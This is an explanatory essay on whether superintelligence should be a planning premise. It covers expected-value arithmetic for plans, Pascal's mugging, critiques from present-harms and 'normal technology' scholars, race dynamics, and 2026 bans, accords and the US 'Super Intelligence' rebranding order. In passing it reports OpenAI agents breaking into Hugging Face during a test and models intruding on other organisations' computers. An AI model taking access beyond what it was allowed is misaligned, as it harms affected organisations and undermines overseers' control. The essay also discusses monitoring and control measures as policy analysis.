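A planning premise is an assumption that an organisation bases decisions on without being certain it is true. For example, engineers in Tokyo design tall buildings for an earthquake that may not happen during the building's lifetime. The second half of step 6 is that superintelligence matters enough to be a planning premise. Whether it does depends on how likely superintelligence is and on what a plan for it would cost and achieve.

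### What a plan is worth

A plan that costs C is worth its cost when

p × r × L > C

- p is the chance that superintelligence arrives in the period the plan covers.
- r is how much the plan lowers the chance of disaster if superintelligence does arrive. A plan that cuts this chance from 10 to 9 per cent has an r of 0.01.
- L is the loss from the disaster, in money.

Suppose that L is 100 trillion dollars, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. For p, take the results of the sceptic and the believer in the last section, 0.03 and 0.59. (Both were invented and have no date attached, so they serve here only as a low and a high example.) The costs and effects of the two plans below are also invented:

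| Plan | Cost | r | Worth if p is 0.03 | Worth if p is 0.59 | Pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme | $10 billion | 0.01 | $30 billion | $590 billion | 1 per cent |
| Worldwide halt | $1 trillion | 0.1 | $300 billion | $5.9 trillion | 10 per cent |

The research programme is worthwhile for both of them, but the halt is worthwhile only for the believer. "Planning for superintelligence" therefore involves several decisions, and a person can reasonably favour some and oppose others.

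The sceptic's verdict on the halt could easily change, though. The sceptic's total was about 0.13 when it included the cases where the argument fails but the machine arrives anyway, which is just enough to justify the halt.

The believer's verdict depends on r, which can't exceed the chance of disaster that the plan is meant to reduce. Someone who thinks superintelligence would go wrong only 2 per cent of the time can't give any plan an r above 0.02. At that value, the halt is worthwhile only if p is above 50 per cent.

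### What the formula leaves out

An assessment of a plan should count any good that the plan prevents. About 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligent machine would have prevented one death in ten, a halt that delayed it by a year would lead to six million more deaths, which a budget in dollars could easily omit.

However, the loss may be far greater than $100 trillion. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports that Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10 per cent. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, eight billion deaths come to about 10¹⁷ dollars, a thousand times the L in the table, and the halt is worth its cost at any p above 0.01 per cent.

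Surveys give some guidance on p, but nobody has measured r for any plan. It could be negative if a plan backfires. A plan's r also depends on which other plans are carried out. If ten research programmes would all prevent the same disaster, paying for all ten may achieve little more than paying for the best two.

The formula also leaves out timing. A government that can impose a measure within months may do better to wait for more evidence, especially if the measure is expensive. But it can't put off research that takes twenty years, because that research is useless if the machine arrives in ten. This strengthens the case for starting cheap, slow preparations early.

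### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Yudkowsky devised a thought experiment in 2007 that Bostrom later wrote up as a dialogue. In it, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give Pascal an enormous number of extra days of happy life. Pascal is almost sure the mugger is lying, but however small a probability he gives to the promise, the mugger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet looks like a good bet.

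Critics say that people who warn about superintelligence do the same thing with losses. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in future if humanity survives. By that estimate, lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. At $13 million a life, the trillion-dollar halt would be worth its cost even if the chance of superintelligence were one in ten billion. This method can justify almost any plan at almost any probability, so it doesn't help people choose between plans.

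The calculation in the table does not need such numbers. The sceptic's figures give the research programme a 0.03 × 0.01 chance of averting a disaster, or about 1 in 3,300, and the loss is only a year of world output. Governments already pay to track asteroids, although the chance that a kilometre-wide one will hit the Earth this century is around 1 in 5,000.

Ignoring every probability below a fixed cut-off, as some philosophers would do to deal with the mugger, can mean ignoring a danger that is quite likely overall. Anyone can divide such a danger into a million different ways it might happen, each with a probability below the cut-off. A simpler safeguard is to check whether a plan is still worthwhile when L is a loss of ordinary size. A plan that is worthwhile only if L includes all future generations relies on an r too small for anyone to estimate. There may be an equally small chance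 that the plan causes the disaster, and the same enormous L would multiply that chance too.

### Harms that already exist

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause work on their most powerful models for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored what companies were already doing. They pointed to the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. On this view, the time ministers spend on superintelligence leaves them less time to help people whom AI is harming now.

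Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in 2025, in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's potential catastrophes, its present harms or its benefits. Those who read about catastrophes became more worried about them but no less worried about present harms. Throughout, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophes.

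The experiments are good evidence that readers can worry about both. They are weaker evidence about governments, because parliaments can hold only a limited number of hearings and research councils have limited budgets. The experiments measured opinions, so they can't show whether politicians who debate extinction spend less time addressing workplace surveillance.

Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes a stronger version of the objection from the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein: "The risk isn't the software. It's the technofascists." She also denied any risk of superintelligence coming. If she is right, p is close to zero and plans aimed only at superintelligence are a waste. Anyone who thinks p is a few per cent needs a different reason to drop those plans that need few resources.

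The two sides share at least one concern, the concentration of power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that even if companies managed to control superintelligence, they would concentrate power to an extreme degree, because the machines would obey a handful of people. Gebru and Bender already object to a milder form of this. Outside audits and whistleblower protections would help against both forms.

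### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the premise more systematically. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Such technologies change the world a great deal, but slowly, because people and organisations have to change too. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades as well, particularly in fields such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous.

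They also think the debate focuses too much on intelligence and too little on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People have become powerful through tools and institutions without growing better brains, and they can use AI as another tool. People can also keep AI under control with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and computer security.

They recommend policies that build resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Examples include reporting incidents, strengthening cyber defences and giving defenders good AI tools. They oppose policies that keep powerful models in a few hands, because these concentrate power and leave everyone else unprepared if a model leaks. They think a drastic plan for superintelligence could make an ordinary technology more dangerous.

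The argument about slow adoption is strongest for AI's effects on the economy and weaker for accidents inside AI companies, which can happen before any customer adopts the system. For example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Anthropic's figures on the code that Claude writes suggest that AI companies also adopt their own products quickly.

Resilience also has a limit, because societies become resilient largely by learning from failures, as airlines have done from crashes, and they can't learn from a failure that nobody survives. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that AI systems won't suddenly gain enough power to cause such a failure, so the disagreement is again about how probable it is.

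Even so, resilience is often worth buying whoever is right. Suppose a cyber defence programme costs $50 billion and has an r of 0.01. At a p of 0.03, its protection against superintelligence is worth only $30 billion, so the sceptic should reject it if that is its only benefit. If it also prevents $40 billion of damage from ordinary hackers, it is worth $70 billion and the sceptic should accept it.

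### Who gains from the talk

Companies that sell AI benefit from the idea that it may soon surpass everyone, because it attracts investors and makes today's products look more impressive. The idea may also lead to rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that people who promise salvation by AI and people who predict doom are spreading the same hype.

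Critics can find some support in the latest warnings. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay called *Superintelligence is Arriving*, which asked the industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang didn't say Meta would slow down or stop, or that governments should make it do so. Fithian wanted democratic governments, not the industry, to set the agenda.

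But a claim that companies profit from can still be true. Turing and Good raised the possibility of machines beyond human control long before anyone could make money from it, and some of the people who now want a ban do not sell AI. A better response to the companies' financial interest is to give less weight to what they say. If a company would announce that superintelligence is near whether or not it was, the announcement should not change anyone's estimate of how likely that is.

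Actions that require the company to give something up are better evidence. Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that on 30 November Dario Amodei said Anthropic would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors. A delay like this may lose sales, so it suggests that Anthropic believes at least some of its own warnings. But the sacrifice is small. If the field's effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it grows by only about 30 per cent in six weeks.

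### Whether planning speeds up a race

Telling governments that superintelligence would transform the world may persuade them to build it first. This has probably happened with companies. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, who has spent much of his life warning about AI, had done more than anyone to speed up AGI, partly by getting people interested in it.

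A plan that speeds up the race can do more harm than good even if it makes the machine safer. Suppose that superintelligence has a 30 per cent chance of arriving and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it does, which gives a 3 per cent chance of disaster. A research programme lowers the 10 per cent to 9, but its publicity raises the chance of arrival to 34 per cent. The overall chance of disaster rises to 0.34 × 0.09, or 3.06 per cent.

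Whether the premise encourages a race depends on what people think the winner gets. Imagine two countries that can each race or hold back. The first to build a machine it can control gains 10 points and the other country loses 10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If the builder loses control, both countries lose 100. The average results for one of them are as follows:

| Chance of losing control | Its choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
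|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| None | Race | 10 | 0 |
| 20 per cent | Hold back | 0 | −28 |
| 20 per cent | Race | −12 | −20 |

If there is no danger of losing control, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the danger is 20 per cent, each does best to hold back if the other does too, but to race if the other races, so each needs good evidence of what the other is doing.

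American politicians hold both views of the prize. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes President Donald Trump as saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States leads China "by a lot". In the same week, Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. The table's numbers are invented, but they show why inspections matter so much to people who fear losing control.

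Several companies have already named superintelligence as their goal, so planners won't prevent a race by keeping quiet about it. They can still affect how the race goes by including the danger of losing control in their plans, which gives both sides a reason to negotiate. If a plan describes superintelligence only as a prize, a rival has a reason to hurry.

### How institutions use the premise

Google DeepMind has planned for superhuman AI since at least April 2025, when Rohin Shah and colleagues published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. One assumption behind their safety research is that AI systems won't stop improving once they match the most capable people. People can't reliably check the work of a system that outdoes them, so Shah and colleagues plan to use AI to help, for example by having one system look for flaws in another's answers.

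Even a low probability of superintelligence justifies this planning, because the company loses little if AI stops at the human level. The tools it developed would still help it supervise ordinary models. If AI went further and the company hadn't prepared, its supervision would fail when it was most needed.

Justifying a ban requires much more confidence in the premise. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, at least until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Such a ban would restrict companies less than a halt to all advanced AI, because they could go on building other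 systems, but only if someone can tell which projects are heading towards superintelligence.

In September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Sanders repeated his demands on the Senate floor on 2 December, calling AI a national emergency. In Britain more than 70 members of both houses of parliament backed a ban, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another "warning shot".

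AI companies have asked for limits that go further than research but stop short of a ban. On 30 November Amodei called for a legal limit on how fast AI can build itself. The same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", with proof of sufficient safeguards before each new level. They want shared standards so that careful companies don't fall behind. Such standards are a sensible response to racing, but they would also protect OpenAI from competitors willing to take more risks.

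### Planning with a vague word

A limit on how far machines get ahead of people requires measuring the lead, but intelligence has no agreed scale. Wang's essay has the same problem when it imagines superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than humans in every field. Critics conclude that nobody can plan for something so poorly defined, because nobody could tell when it had arrived or whether a plan had worked.

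People often plan for things with vague boundaries. Hospitals store masks for pandemics even though epidemiologists can disagree about when an outbreak becomes one. Research and efforts to build resilience need only a rough idea of what might come. A ban needs a more precise definition, because engineers have to know which projects would be crimes. The vagueness of "superintelligence" is therefore mainly a problem for the most restrictive plans.

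The bill by Sanders and Casar shows how hard it is to separate superintelligence from other AI. According to Roll Call, it covers AI that either exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. The second condition concerns danger, so a system good only at designing viruses could meet it without being superintelligent. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. These are easier to test for than superintelligence, but they may cover too many systems. For example, Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2019, bluffed, so the bill could ban it if a court read "deceive humans" literally.

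### What the American government means by "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text. Section 3 of the order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that this means any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives.

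A program that recommends films is superintelligent by that definition. A machine that had taken up objectives of its own might not be, although it is the kind of machine that worries researchers most. As Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, puts it, Trump is rebranding AI with "an existing term of art". The government and the researchers are using one word for two different things:

| Who uses the term | What it covers | Do researchers mean the same? |
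|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | AI that can far outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | AI that exceeds human cognition across domains, or could destroy humanity | Partly |
| Trump's order, September 2026 | all AI, as American law defines it | No |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | AI that could get further and further ahead of people | Yes |

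The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition. The definition has to reflect the abilities the order attributes to today's leading systems, such as amplifying human ingenuity. A system can amplify human ingenuity without surpassing anyone, so even the new one need not match the researchers' definition.

The name of a policy is therefore no guide to whether it relies on the premise. On the day he signed the order, Trump and six technology companies also signed an accord on super intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the dates set at a meeting on 3 December:

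- By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It must also announce how it will bring in controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for these controls are to be in place, and a committee of independent board members should have met to review whether the company is complying.

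These controls would make sense even if AI never surpassed people, because today's models have already broken into other organisations' computers. They might also help with stronger systems later. But nothing obliges a company to keep its promises, and Casar objected in September that no other industry regulates itself through voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

The same is true of the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the United States and China announced in September. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to call AI "super intelligence". If so, the dialogue is about AI in general. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described its aims before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists them as preventing misunderstandings,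 sharing good methods of testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and alerting each other to serious incidents. These modest measures suit Narayanan and Kapoor's approach at least as well as a plan for superintelligence. A working channel between the two governments would still be a useful start if they ever wanted to negotiate a limit.

After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this. The article calls the technology "SI" and then quotes Wang's warning that people might not keep control of superintelligence. A reader who takes "SI" to mean superintelligence could easily believe that the two presidents have agreed on how to control machines far more intelligent than people.

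The confusion could spread to companies' accounts. In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that a binding rule would probably need a formal process and could be challenged on free-speech grounds. If the rule took effect, a company selling an ordinary chatbot would have to describe its product to investors with the same term as a company that believed it was close to outdoing every human expert.
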